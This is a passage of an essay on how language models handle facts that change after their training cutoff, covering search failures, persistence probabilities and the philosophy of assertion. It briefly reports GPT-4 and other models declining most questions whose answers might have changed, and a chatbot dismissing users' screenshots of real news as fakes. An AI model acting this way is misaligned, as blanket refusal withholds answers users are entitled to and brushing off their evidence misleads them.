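To see what the models searched for, the researchers also ran all eight with a shared search tool that recorded every query. The system prompt gave the current date and a knowledge cutoff for the model, and told it to search before answering if a fact might have changed since that cutoff. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the dead person in only 26.5 percent of cases at low effort and 60 percent at high effort.

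In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, the model ran no search that could have revealed the change in at least 75 percent of its failures on requests involving deaths. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68 percent of these requests at low effort and 23 percent at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80 percent of the time, close to the other models. Its main weakness was apparently failing to search, though the requests for which it did search may also have been easier.

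The comparison between effort levels is better evidence, because the same models answered the same requests. For deaths, moving from low to high effort reduced failures in which the model ran no relevant search by an average of 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1. For offices, the changes were 9.1 and 9.4 points. More reasoning seems to help mainly by prompting the model to check. GPT-5.4's accuracy on deaths rose from 35.5 to 94.5 percent, while Kimi K2.6, which already searched for most changes at low effort, stayed at 78.5 percent.

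A model can search for the right person and still miss what has changed. When asked for British artists to commission for a digital landscape, Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes, found older coverage of them and recommended him, although he had died on 11 June 2026.

Even searching for whether someone is alive can return only outdated testimony. When asked for guest curators for a vintage car show, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025 hot rod cams flathead". Iskenderian had died in February 2026, but every result predated his death, and several described his 103rd and 104th birthday parties. The model recommended him and gave his age as 105. It had evidently used the current date to calculate his age, yet it put the previous year in its query. Some models in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests were similarly inconsistent, giving one year while using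 a verb tense that implied another.

Undated pages cause similar errors. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for current chief ministers of Indian states who had once been railway minister. It found an undated government page that presented Mamata Banerjee as chief minister of West Bengal, and recommended her as the current chief minister. She had left office on 9 May. A second search had shown that the chief minister of Bihar had resigned in April, but the model didn't check whether Banerjee had also left office.

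### Searching from a guess

In these examples, the models often searched for a name they already had in mind. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find. They traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

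The researchers also gave six models four attempts at each question without any tools. On average, the models got 26.1 percent of the questions right at least once. When the researchers let the models search a document collection stripped of every page that supported the right answer, the figure fell to 6.2 percent.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The evidence on queries supports this, but the result with the missing pages complicates it. When the search turned up only irrelevant or misleading pages, the models often abandoned answers they could have given from memory. A model that kept its trained answer would have scored about the same with and without the search tool. The models seem to have trouble judging how much weight to give a search result, which could lead them either to ignore good evidence or to accept bad evidence.

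One test uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so models can't answer them from memory. Every model scored below 2 percent without search. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both.

### When the page contradicts the model

Sometimes a model retrieves a report of a change and still gives the old answer. GLM-5.1 was searching for former University of California quarterbacks who could help with a museum exhibit. Its results included a *Sports Illustrated* report from 12 May 2026 headed "Cal Quarterback Great Craig Morton Dies at 83", but it recommended Morton and suggested he might have a slight edge over the other candidate. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a Wikipedia article saying that Viktor Orbán had been prime minister of Hungary until 2026, then listed him as prime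 minister "since 2010". Both models were running at high effort, and each answered correctly when asked directly about the person it had got wrong.

Other experiments study this conflict by giving models a text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse with contradictory text on all tasks that required knowledge, even when the model was supposed to rely on the text alone. When models were supposed to ignore the text, they were more likely to stick to their trained knowledge if the text was implausible. This tendency would help against hoaxes, but it could also make a model reject a true report of something as unlikely as Maduro's capture.

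Facts that change might be especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in tests on the DynamicQA dataset, altered texts persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change over time. If this holds generally, retrieval is least effective for the facts that most need it. But *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), which repeats this study and another that reached the opposite conclusion, finds that the result depends strongly on the dataset.

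Search can also fail to help when the retrieved text includes outdated information. Phukan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents instead of artificial ones. Models updated their answers more often than earlier work had reported, but they were less likely to do so when the text also contained their old answer. This matters for changes of office because a news report about a new mayor usually names the previous one. Phukan and colleagues also cite HoH, a 2025 benchmark in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the search had also returned current ones.

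The page about Banerjee shows that a model shouldn't accept everything it retrieves. For a fact that can change, it matters whether the page is more recent than the model's information. The report of Morton's death carried a date, came from an established magazine, and described an event later than anything in the model's training data. An undated page that matches what a model learned in training adds much less evidence, since it may be just as old.

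### Deciding what to check

One remedy is to tell a model to verify every fact its answer depends on. Phukan and colleagues expect this would help but argue that it scales poorly. An answer that recommends Hoare doesn't state that he is alive, so the model would first have to list its unstated assumptions and then check each one for each candidate. If a candidate fails, the model must check the replacement too. GPT-5.4's results give some idea of how many searches this could take. On 200 requests about deaths common to five models, GPT-5.4 at high effort had the highest score of the five, 90.5 percent, and made a median of 16 searches per request.

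They suggest checking selectively instead, weighing the chance that an assumption no longer holds against its importance to the answer. One simple version of this rule is to check an assumption if

p × L > c

where *p* is the probability that the assumption is no longer true, *L* is the cost of relying on it if it is false, and *c* is the cost of a search. Suppose that inviting a dead person to write a foreword is as costly as 50 searches. The model should then check whether a candidate is alive if the chance that they have died since its information ended is above 2 percent.

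Phukan and colleagues take their results on deaths as evidence that how often a fact changes isn't a sufficient guide, because a death is rare but rules out every recommendation that involves the person. But death is not rare among the people in many of these requests, which often ask for "veteran" figures. Hoare was 92, an age at which roughly one man in five dies within a year, and Iskenderian was 104. A model that estimated *p* from a candidate's age rather than the general death rate would have had good reason to check whether both men were still alive.

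Selective checking can't catch a change that the model doesn't look for. Phukan and colleagues imagine a user who asks where to go on safari next month, when a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. A model might confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without checking for a drought. They therefore propose combining checking with regular training on recent text. Such training shortens the period in which changes can go unnoticed. It can also suggest what to check. For example, reports of the coming election in Paris could have prompted a model to check whether Hidalgo was still mayor.

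## How likely is an old report to be still true?

A model that checks only the assumptions most likely to be outdated has to estimate how likely each one is to have changed. AI researchers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed, because robots also have to act on things they observed some time ago.

### Persistence by default

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that could work out in a formal language whether a strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program needs rules about what each action changes. A rule that painting a block makes it red doesn't logically imply that the block is still on the table, so a programmer would have to add that painting a block doesn't move it, that moving a block doesn't change its colour, and so on for every action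 and property. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines it as the problem of how to avoid having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

Many planning programs used a default rule that a fact, once true, stays true until something makes it false. *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence* describes the underlying reasoning as ruling out every action that could have caused a change. That may be possible in a world of blocks, but a language model can't do it for the period after its training. If the model applies the default anyway, it will treat the facts in its corpus as current no matter how much time has passed.

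*Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train. He can predict that it will be gone the next time he rides that train, although he can't say who will take it or when. The paper therefore replaces the default rule with survivor functions, which give the probability that a fact is still true after a given time. For example, a robot that loads trucks at a factory might assume that the probability of a truck still being at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes, which leaves 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, after an hour.

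A program can estimate a survivor function from the recorded durations of *n* past cases. The estimate starts at 1 and drops by 1/*n* at each duration. With ten past directors of a museum, for example, it would drop by 0.1 at the length of each director's tenure.

### A constant rate of change

The simplest survivor function assumes that a fact changes at a constant rate *r* per year. Divide *t* years into *n* equal steps, with a chance of *rt*/*n* of a change in each. The probability of no change in any step is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, and as the steps get shorter this approaches

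S(t) = exp(−rt)

This is the persistence probability. Setting it equal to a threshold *p* and solving for *t* gives the longest elapsed time for which the probability stays at or above *p*:

t = −ln(p) / r

If a fact changes every six years on average, *r* is 1/6. The table applies both formulas to four kinds of report. The rates are assumptions, and the 18-month gap between cutoff and question is within the range estimated earlier.

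| Report | Rate per year | Still true after 18 months | Time until the probability falls to 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A city is the country's capital | 0.001 | 0.9985 | 51 years |
| A person with a 6 percent yearly risk of death is alive | 0.062 | 0.91 | 10 months |
| Someone holds an office with a mean tenure of six years | 0.167 | 0.78 | Less than 4 months |
| A version of a program is the latest (replaced every four months on average) | 3 | 0.01 | 6 days |

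Whether a probability of 0.95 is enough for a plain assertion depends on what assertion requires. If 0.95 is the right threshold, a model released five months after its cutoff already falls below it on the day of release for claims about who holds the office.

Elapsed time should be counted from the date of the model's latest evidence, which may be well before the cutoff. Suppose the only mention of a museum director dates from three years before the corpus closed, and the user asks 18 months after it closed. With a mean tenure of six years, the probability that the director is still in the post is exp(−4.5/6), or 0.47. The absence of any later report of a successor raises this probability by an amount that depends on the coverage. If the corpus had a 0.9 probability of mentioning a successor appointed before it closed, Bayes' rule gives 0.73. If it had only a 0.2 probability, the result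 is 0.51.

The formula also treats every change as final. A 2019 report that "Donald Trump is president" was false by 2022 but is true again in 2026.

### Dates known in advance

A constant rate spreads the risk of change evenly over the year, but elections concentrate it on a few days. Suppose a model's knowledge ends in January 2026, and a mayoral election is due that March. The mayor has a 2 percent yearly chance of leaving between elections and, if standing again, a 60 percent chance of staying in office. If the mayor does stand again, the probability that a January report naming the mayor is still true after *t* years is exp(−0.02*t*) before the election and 0.6 times that afterwards.

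| Asking time | Constant rate, mean tenure of six years | Election in March, mayor stands | Election in March, mayor doesn't stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| April 2026 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0 |

The constant rate is slightly too cautious before the election and much too confident after it. For Hidalgo, it would still give a probability of 0.86 in December. A corpus that mentioned the coming election could have supported a better estimate. If it also contained an announcement that the mayor wouldn't stand again, it would have shown when the sentences naming her as mayor would stop being true.

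Dean and Kanazawa discuss a similar case, in which some truck drivers leave a factory after an announcement that it will close in 15 minutes, while an announcement of free coffee and doughnuts makes others willing to wait. Dean and Kanazawa regard an abrupt drop in a survivor function as a sign that the program's rules omit some event.

Some statements imply a date when they will stop being true. In one prompt from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, a model must calculate the exact expiry date if a user has given a duration such as "for 6 weeks". For a lasting change, such as a move to a new city, it must give a date far in the future. But the prompt asks for the latest plausible date, which can be long after doubt becomes reasonable. If officeholders leave at a constant rate and serve six years on average, each has a 5 percent chance of lasting 18 years, so a date 18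 years away is arguably still plausible.

### How fast medical reviews go out of date

Real rates of change are hard to measure because someone has to notice and date each change. Medicine has some of the best data. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of treatments published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a change in the statistical significance of a main result, a change of at least 50 percent in the size of an effect, or new information about harm. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years.

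If the rate *r* is constant, a median of 5.5 years gives *r* = ln(2)/5.5, or about 0.13 a year. The table compares this constant rate with what happened.

| Time since publication | Predicted share with a signal | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At publication | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| 2 years | 22% | 23% |

The formula does well at two years and worst on the day of publication, when seven of the reviews already needed updating. This is probably because a review's evidence ends when its authors finish searching for trials, which can be long before a journal publishes it. Within a year of the end of the search, only 4 percent of the reviews showed signs of needing an update, and within two years 11 percent did. Someone who estimates the age of a model's knowledge from its release date also starts counting too late.

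Reviews also differ widely from the average. Those on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimated median of just under three years for fields where researchers publish a lot. After 18 months, the persistence probability would be about 0.83 with a median of 5.5 years and 0.71 with a median of three. A signal doesn't necessarily mean that a review's conclusion is now false, so these figures probably overstate how fast conclusions become false.

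Records of updates are a poor substitute for this kind of study. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, 63 percent of 8,141 reviews of interventions had no update, and the median time to an update for the rest was 57 months. These numbers measure how often reviewers revise their work, but reviewers may leave an outdated review alone for years or update one whose conclusion hasn't changed.

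### Does the risk depend on how long a fact has lasted?

At a constant rate, someone who took office yesterday and someone who took office ten years ago are equally likely to leave in the next year. The Weibull distribution relaxes this assumption:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

Here *t* is the time since the fact became true, *τ* sets the time scale, and *κ* determines whether the risk of change falls as the fact ages (below 1), stays constant (1) or rises (above 1). If *τ* is six years, the chance that an officeholder stays another 18 months is as follows.

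| κ | Just appointed | Six years in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) fitted this distribution to revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles and to the records of 1,163 simulated patients. In almost every group of facts that changed at all, *κ* was below 1, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, with a *κ* of 1.48, which Karhade attributes to their fixed schedules.

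These results are weak evidence about how long facts stay true. On Wikipedia, Karhade counted a value as replaced when editors changed the text enough, whether or not the underlying fact had changed. By this measure, the opening sentences of articles lasted a median of only 43 days, even though the articles included ones on DNA and the Roman Empire. The patients were simulated, so their results depend on the simulator's rules.

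A falling risk can also come from mixing different kinds of facts. Suppose that half of the facts in a collection change at a rate of 0.001 a year and the other half at a rate of 1. The average rate is 0.5 at first. After three years, most of the changeable facts have changed, and the average rate among those that haven't is about 0.05, although no individual fact has become more stable. If a model can't tell which kind of fact it has, a long unchanged history is still useful evidence that the fact is stable.

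Applying one rate to every fact can work worse than ignoring age. Karhade tested this on artificial data, scoring from 0 to 1 how well a search ranked current facts near the top. Ignoring age scored 0.274, while a single rate scored 0.015 because it pushed permanent facts down the list for being old. Separate rates for different kinds of facts, settings and individual cases scored 0.260, still slightly below ignoring age, though they did marginally better on some other measures.

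*HALO* (2025), a method for filtering outdated facts from databases, estimates a fact's half-life as half the average interval between updates. This is too short if the fact changes at a constant rate, because the half-life is then ln(2), or about 0.69, times the average interval. For an office that changes hands every six years on average, that gives 4.2 years instead of three. Half the average would be correct if the office changed hands exactly every six years and we didn't know when the last change had been.

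### What happens if a system assumes that no time has passed

A model that treats the last month of its training data as the present in effect sets *t* to zero, so every persistence probability is 1. After 18 months, this makes hardly any difference for the capital city. For the office, the model assigns probability 1 to a claim that has a 22 percent chance of being false, and for the program, its claim is almost certainly wrong.

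Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured the effect on two systems trained on answers from 2018. One, a version of T5, answered from memory. The other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers scored both on 322 questions, first against the 2018 answers and then against the 2021 answers, 157 of which had changed.

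T5's accuracy fell from 36.0 to 17.4 percent and DPR's from 37.9 to 17.1 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy, called calibration error, roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 for T5 and from 0.22 to 0.43 for DPR. Neither system had any information showing that three years had passed, so their confidence did not change.

If all 322 answers had changed at the same constant rate, that rate would be −ln(165/322)/3, or about 0.22 a year, and an answer would last four and a half years on average. But Zhang and Choi used questions whose answers depend on time, so this rate is much too high for questions in general.

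### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi then trained a small language model to predict how long a fact stays true. They added "lasting" and a blank to the end of a statement, such as one naming Athens as the host of the last Summer Olympics, and the model filled in a length of time. They trained it on about 11,700 facts with dates in Wikidata and 24,000 news sentences that stated a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. Its predictions were within three years of the truth for about 65 percent of facts, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average duration. The mean error was still over eight years because some predictions were far off.

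An answer's adjusted confidence is its original confidence multiplied by the predicted probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training. A comparison method lowers every answer's confidence by the same amount, chosen so that the total reduction is equal under both methods. The table gives the calibration error against the 2021 answers.

| Adjustment | T5 | DPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
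| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in the answers that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Lowering confidence uniformly accounts for most of the improvement, about 63 percent for T5 and 88 percent for DPR. Predicted durations did not help separate right answers from wrong ones for T5, but they did for DPR. A confidence threshold that gave DPR 55 percent accuracy in 2018 gave only 22.4 percent in 2021. Using predicted durations raised this to 43.5 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the uniform reduction.

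The predictions can also help decide when to search. T5 got 20.5 percent of the questions right when it searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia only if the predicted chance of a change was at least 50 percent, and 19.6 percent right when it always searched. The difference is only about three questions, but the first method searched for only 45.7 percent of the questions.

Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their method ignores when a fact became true. In the Athens example, the fact was true for four years, from 2004 to 2008. A system trained in 2007 that counts four years from its training would keep naming Athens until 2011.

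### Can models tell which facts change?

A model could avoid outdated answers by refusing every question whose answer might have changed. When Zhang and Choi put their 322 questions to GPT-4, it declined 95 percent of those whose answers had changed and 79 percent of those whose answers had not. Newer models can be just as indiscriminate. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6 and nearly all the other models tested almost always said no when asked whether a months-old fact about a user was safe to assume. The paper interprets this as generic caution, which may be sensible for personal details but doesn't help a user tell which ones have probably changed.

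Models do better when asked to sort questions by whether their answers can change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) labelled 4,757 questions this way, most of them from real users of a chat assistant. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.81 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.88, while a small classifier trained for the task reached 0.91 and random guessing 0.64. But a two-way label puts a question about the mayor in the same class as one about the latest version of a program, although in the worked cases the version changes 18 times as often.

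A model's uncertainty about its answer poorly predicts whether that answer can change. Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between the two. Elbadry and colleagues found that 31 percent of outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer. This makes sense if confidence mostly reflects how well the model learned a name, since years of coverage can make a former officeholder's name very easy to recall.

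Their detector for facts that changed after the cutoff, which reads a model's activations, did much better. Since the model had no news of the changes, the detector may be picking up something like an estimate of how long such facts last, for instance that football coaches change more often than company owners. To rule out such explanations, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to pairs of models, using facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. In at least 97.5 percent of comparisons, the detector gave the higher score to the model with the earlier cutoff. That excludes explanations based on the question alone. But if a question names a year between the two cutoffs, the detector could instead be responding to whether that year falls after the model's cutoff.

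Other researchers have tried to make models apply dates to particular facts. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained additional weights for a 3-billion-weight model to store facts that later changed, and gave the model the current time as a separate input. They then asked it 62 pairs of questions, each with one question set before a fact changed and one set after. The model didn't get both questions right in any pair. It got 59 pairs right when given the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when given four retrieved dated records.

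*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) also keeps facts outside the weights, in a memory that marks a fact as superseded when a newer one replaces it. This is close to the old default rule, because a fact stays valid until something contradicts it. It works only if the program receives a report of the change.

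## When does an old report no longer justify saying that something is so?

Philosophers disagree about whether a 0.95 probability that a reported fact still holds is enough to justify asserting it without qualification, and some think no probability, however high, is enough by itself.

As a report ages, its claim may become false, people may lose their justification for believing it, and speakers may lose the right to assert it. These don't always happen together. Suppose a January report names a town's mayor, who then wins a close election in March. She is still mayor in December, but the January report no longer justifies believing so, since nobody could have told from it who would win. A visitor who saw a museum director at work this morning is justified in believing that she is still the director, even if she resigned an hour ago. The right to assert can also be missing on its own, as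 when the holder of a lottery ticket has excellent grounds for thinking it will lose but still has no right to say that it will.

A dated claim, such as "As of January 2026, Anne Hidalgo was the mayor of Paris", does not become less justified as the report behind it ages. If it was true in January, it is still true in December, and the evidence for it is just as good. It remains open to correction, because the original report may have been wrong.

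### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

Timothy Williamson holds that a speaker should assert something only if she knows it. This knowledge norm would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true. It would also explain a puzzle about lotteries, which Keith DeRose discusses in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996). If you hold one of 20 million tickets and only one wins, the chance that yours loses is 0.99999995. Yet it seems wrong to say "It's a loser", though "It's probably a loser" seems fine. DeRose's working hypothesis is that the flat statement is wrong because you don't know it is true.

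Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, argues that Williamson is mistaken about the norm. Jennifer Lackey requires less than knowledge. On her view, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, and this must be part of why she asserts it, but she need not believe it. In one of her examples, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't know this, since knowledge requires belief, but she seems to have done nothing wrong in saying it.

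On a third view, a speaker can assert a claim if it is probable enough given their evidence. This view is the easiest to combine with a persistence formula, but lotteries are a serious problem for it. Any threshold low enough to allow ordinary conversation also allows a speaker to say "It's a loser" about a lottery ticket. A defender can reply that the statement is probable enough to assert but misleading, since hearers will assume that the speaker has inside information about the draw.

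A comparison in *Justification knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn, 2020) gives further reason to doubt that justification depends only on probability. We can justifiably believe that Arsenal lost when *The Guardian* reports it, but we can't justifiably believe on the odds alone that a ticket in a fair lottery lost, however many tickets there were. The newspaper surely gets more than one result in 20 million wrong, so with 20 million tickets, the justified belief is the less probable one.

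Using an old report to say who holds an office now relies on both kinds of support. A newspaper from January 2026 that names Hidalgo as mayor supports the claim that she was mayor that month, in the way that *The Guardian* supports the football result. To conclude in December that she is still mayor, a reader also needs the premise that she hasn't left office since. A model with no later information can support that premise only with general expectations about how long mayors stay and when they face elections, much as the ticket holder relies on the odds. These expectations account for very little of the risk of error in February but most of it by December.

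### The parked car and the president

Ordinary knowledge also seems to depend on premises like this. Vogel (1990), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, imagines that you parked your car on Avenue A a few hours ago. Most people would say that you know where it is. But thieves take hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and many people would say you don't know that yours isn't one of them. This is odd, because if your car is still on Avenue A, a thief hasn't driven it away. If you know one thing and recognise that another follows from it, you should know the other thing too. Philosophers call this principle closure.

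Vogel's example of the president, written when George H. W. Bush held the office, is even closer to the Hidalgo sentence. People say they know that Bush is the president, but when asked whether they know that he hasn't had a fatal heart attack in the last five minutes, they say no. Even a person with a 6 percent yearly risk of death has only about one chance in 1.7 million of dying in any given five minutes. If a risk that small rules out knowledge, only people who can see the president know who the president is.

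Vogel calls this conclusion semi-scepticism and notes that it threatens beliefs about the current state of the world beyond our immediate surroundings. That covers nearly every present-tense claim a model could be asked about. Under the knowledge norm, semi-scepticism would make it improper to assert almost anything about absent people and places, whether the speaker's information was five minutes or five years old, so the problem would not be specific to old reports.

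Vogel thinks closure may survive his examples. People may at first treat the chance of theft as zero, then give it more weight once someone mentions it. If so, they never credit you with knowing where the car is while also denying that you know it is still there. But Vogel offers no account of what you do know in these cases, and he suspects that no fully acceptable account is available.

Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) examines several possible solutions and connects them with assertion and practical reasoning. (The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* credits Vogel with stressing the sceptical threat.) One possible solution is that whether a person knows something depends partly on what she stands to lose if she is wrong. You might then know where your car is when a friend asks in passing, but not when you are deciding whether to cancel your theft insurance. For models,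 this would mean that the same old report could be good enough for answering a pub quiz question but not for writing a prescription.

Vogel's comparison with lotteries also gives a way to tell cases apart without solving the whole puzzle. He identifies three features that make car theft resemble a lottery win: it wouldn't be abnormal, you have a statistical reason to think it might happen, and it would be arbitrary to believe that your car is safe but similar cars are not.

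The older a report of who holds an office, the more likely it is that someone else now holds it. Suppose that a corpus named the mayors of 1,000 towns in January 2026, and that mayors leave at a constant rate, after six years on average. By December, about 140 will have left. A mayor's departure is normal, and a model with no further information has no reason to trust one name more than another. If it gives all 1,000 names as the current mayors, about 140 will be wrong.

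Capital cities are different because most likely none of them has moved in eleven months. There are about 200, and if each changes on average once per thousand years, the expected number of changes in that time is about 0.18. So nobody can say that some of the 200 claims must be false. Vogel contrasts the car with a case more like this one, in which a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra that could in principle be a mule in disguise. He thinks the visitor knows that it isn't, because there's no reason to suppose that zoos disguise mules. After fifty years, though, about ten capitals would have moved at the assumed rate, and claims about capitals would start to resemble claims that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

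### News that would have arrived

A person who last read about her mayor eighteen months ago can usually reason that she would have heard if the mayor had left, which is better evidence than the average tenure of mayors. Sanford Goldberg examines this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Someone may justifiably believe, for example, that the New York Yankees haven't moved their stadium to Connecticut because no newspaper has reported it. Many long-held beliefs are supported in this way, because sources that would have reported a change haven't reported one, even if the person hasn't checked for years.

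For silence to count as evidence, some source has to follow the subject and report changes reliably. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear, and the report must be likely to reach the person. We can put this in numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the fact has changed since the last report, and *h* the probability that the person would have heard if it had. If she has heard nothing, the probability that the fact is still true is

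(1 − q) / (1 − qh)

For an office with a mean tenure of six years, *q* is about 0.22 after eighteen months. The effect of silence depends heavily on *h*:

| Person or system | Chance of having heard (*h*) | Probability that the report is still true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the news closely | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Follows it now and then | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Model without search, for changes after its corpus closed | 0 | 0.78 |

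A language model and a person who follows the news may learn who the mayor is from the same article on the same day. Eighteen months later, the person still has nearly as good a reason to believe it, because she would probably have heard if the mayor had left. The model would have received no report either way, so the absence of one is not evidence that the mayor is still in office.

Users can also misinterpret the lack of any report of a change. Someone may think that a system trained on much of the web would surely have picked up Hidalgo's departure, and so trust its answer as she would trust a neighbour who reads the papers. That inference is fairly good for a departure in 2020 but worthless for one after the cutoff. A search makes the lack of a report informative again, but only if the query would have turned up a report of the change. Many of the queries that Phukan and colleagues recorded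 in their BlindToChange tests would not have done so.

### Evidence that other people have

Sometimes there is news that hasn't reached someone. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman (1973) describes the assassination of a leader whose associates, fearing a coup, announce on national television that he survived and that the bullet killed a secret service agent. A reporter has already telephoned the true story to his newspaper, and a woman called Jill reads it without having heard the announcement. Her belief is true and well grounded, but Harman thinks she doesn't know that the leader is dead, because she lacks evidence that everyone else has. He thinks she would know if a saboteur had cut the wire to the transmitter, so that nobody outside the studio heard the denial. Harman admits that he can't give a general rule for when missing evidence matters.

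The case shows that newer testimony isn't always better. If a model's training data ended just before a false report of a resignation began to circulate, the model would name the right person for the post while recent newspapers named the wrong one. On Harman's view, a user who believed the model still wouldn't know who held the post.

In another of Harman's examples, your friend Donald told you in June that he would spend the whole summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. Harman says you might well know in July that he is there, but not if your unopened post contains letters in which Donald falsely claims to be in San Francisco. Without the letters, Donald's report from June still gives you knowledge in July because he said how long he would be away. By November, it would no longer give you any reason to think he was in Italy. Likewise, a report of a mayor's election supports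 the belief that the winner is mayor far better during the term than afterwards.

Harman also argues that new evidence can destroy knowledge that a person had before seeing it. He is answering an argument that would excuse a system for ignoring news. If I know something, the argument goes, any evidence against it must be misleading, and it seems that I should disregard evidence I know to be misleading. ChatGPT's replies after the attack on Caracas, which dismissed users' screenshots as fakes, fit this pattern. But if the new evidence destroys my knowledge, I no longer have that reason to disregard it.

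A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. According to Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Harman thought that evidence a person lacks undermines her knowledge but leaves her justification intact. Goldberg thinks this position can't be maintained, and that such evidence either doesn't affect whether she knows or undermines her knowledge by defeating her justification.

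Goldberg has also argued that people are sometimes at fault for lacking evidence. In *Should have known* (2017), he gives three conditions: other people have a legitimate expectation about what a person knows, she could meet it only by knowing a certain fact, and she doesn't know that fact. He argues that all three can hold even when her evidence didn't put her in a position to know it. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) considers professional expectations, among others. For example, a patient expects a doctor to have heard that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, and the doctor can't excuse herself by saying that she stopped reading the bulletins.

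Critics reply that this confuses justified belief with responsible inquiry. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, quoted in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, and accept that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions". *Against normative defeat* (2021) also opposes the idea that evidence a person should have had, but didn't, can weaken her justification.

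Whether the system is justified in saying "Hidalgo is the mayor" doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. If the prompt gives the date as December 2026 and the corpus mentioned an election in March, the system already has information that undermines the claim, so the objection doesn't rely on news it should have looked up. The dispute matters more when the corpus contains no sign of a change, as when an unexpected trial result leads doctors to abandon a standard drug.

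### Three old sentences in December 2026

Suppose that a model with a stated cutoff of January 2026 is asked a question in December. It has no search, but its prompt includes the correct date. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the model is a speaker. The table lists the verdict on three sentences under each norm, with a threshold of 0.95 for the probability view. "Drug A" is an invented first-choice treatment.

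| Sentence | Only what one knows | Only what it is reasonable to believe | Only what has a probability of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" | No, because it is false | No, because of the election | No (0.59 at most) |
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Yes, unless semi-scepticism is right | Yes | Yes (0.999) |
| "Drug A is the recommended treatment" | Only if the recommendation still stands, and perhaps not even then | Depends on how fast the field moves | Probably not (about 0.89) |

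The 0.59 comes from the earlier example, in which the mayor runs again and has a 60 percent chance of staying in office. The 0.89 is based on the assumption that the recommendation goes out of date as fast as the medical reviews that Shojania and colleagues followed, which may be too pessimistic.

In February 2026, all three norms would have allowed the Hidalgo sentence, at least if we set semi-scepticism aside, because the January report was a month old and there had been no election since. The report stopped justifying the sentence when the election came in March. A report of the same age about an official with four years left to serve would still have been good evidence, so no single maximum age for reports could give the right result in both cases.

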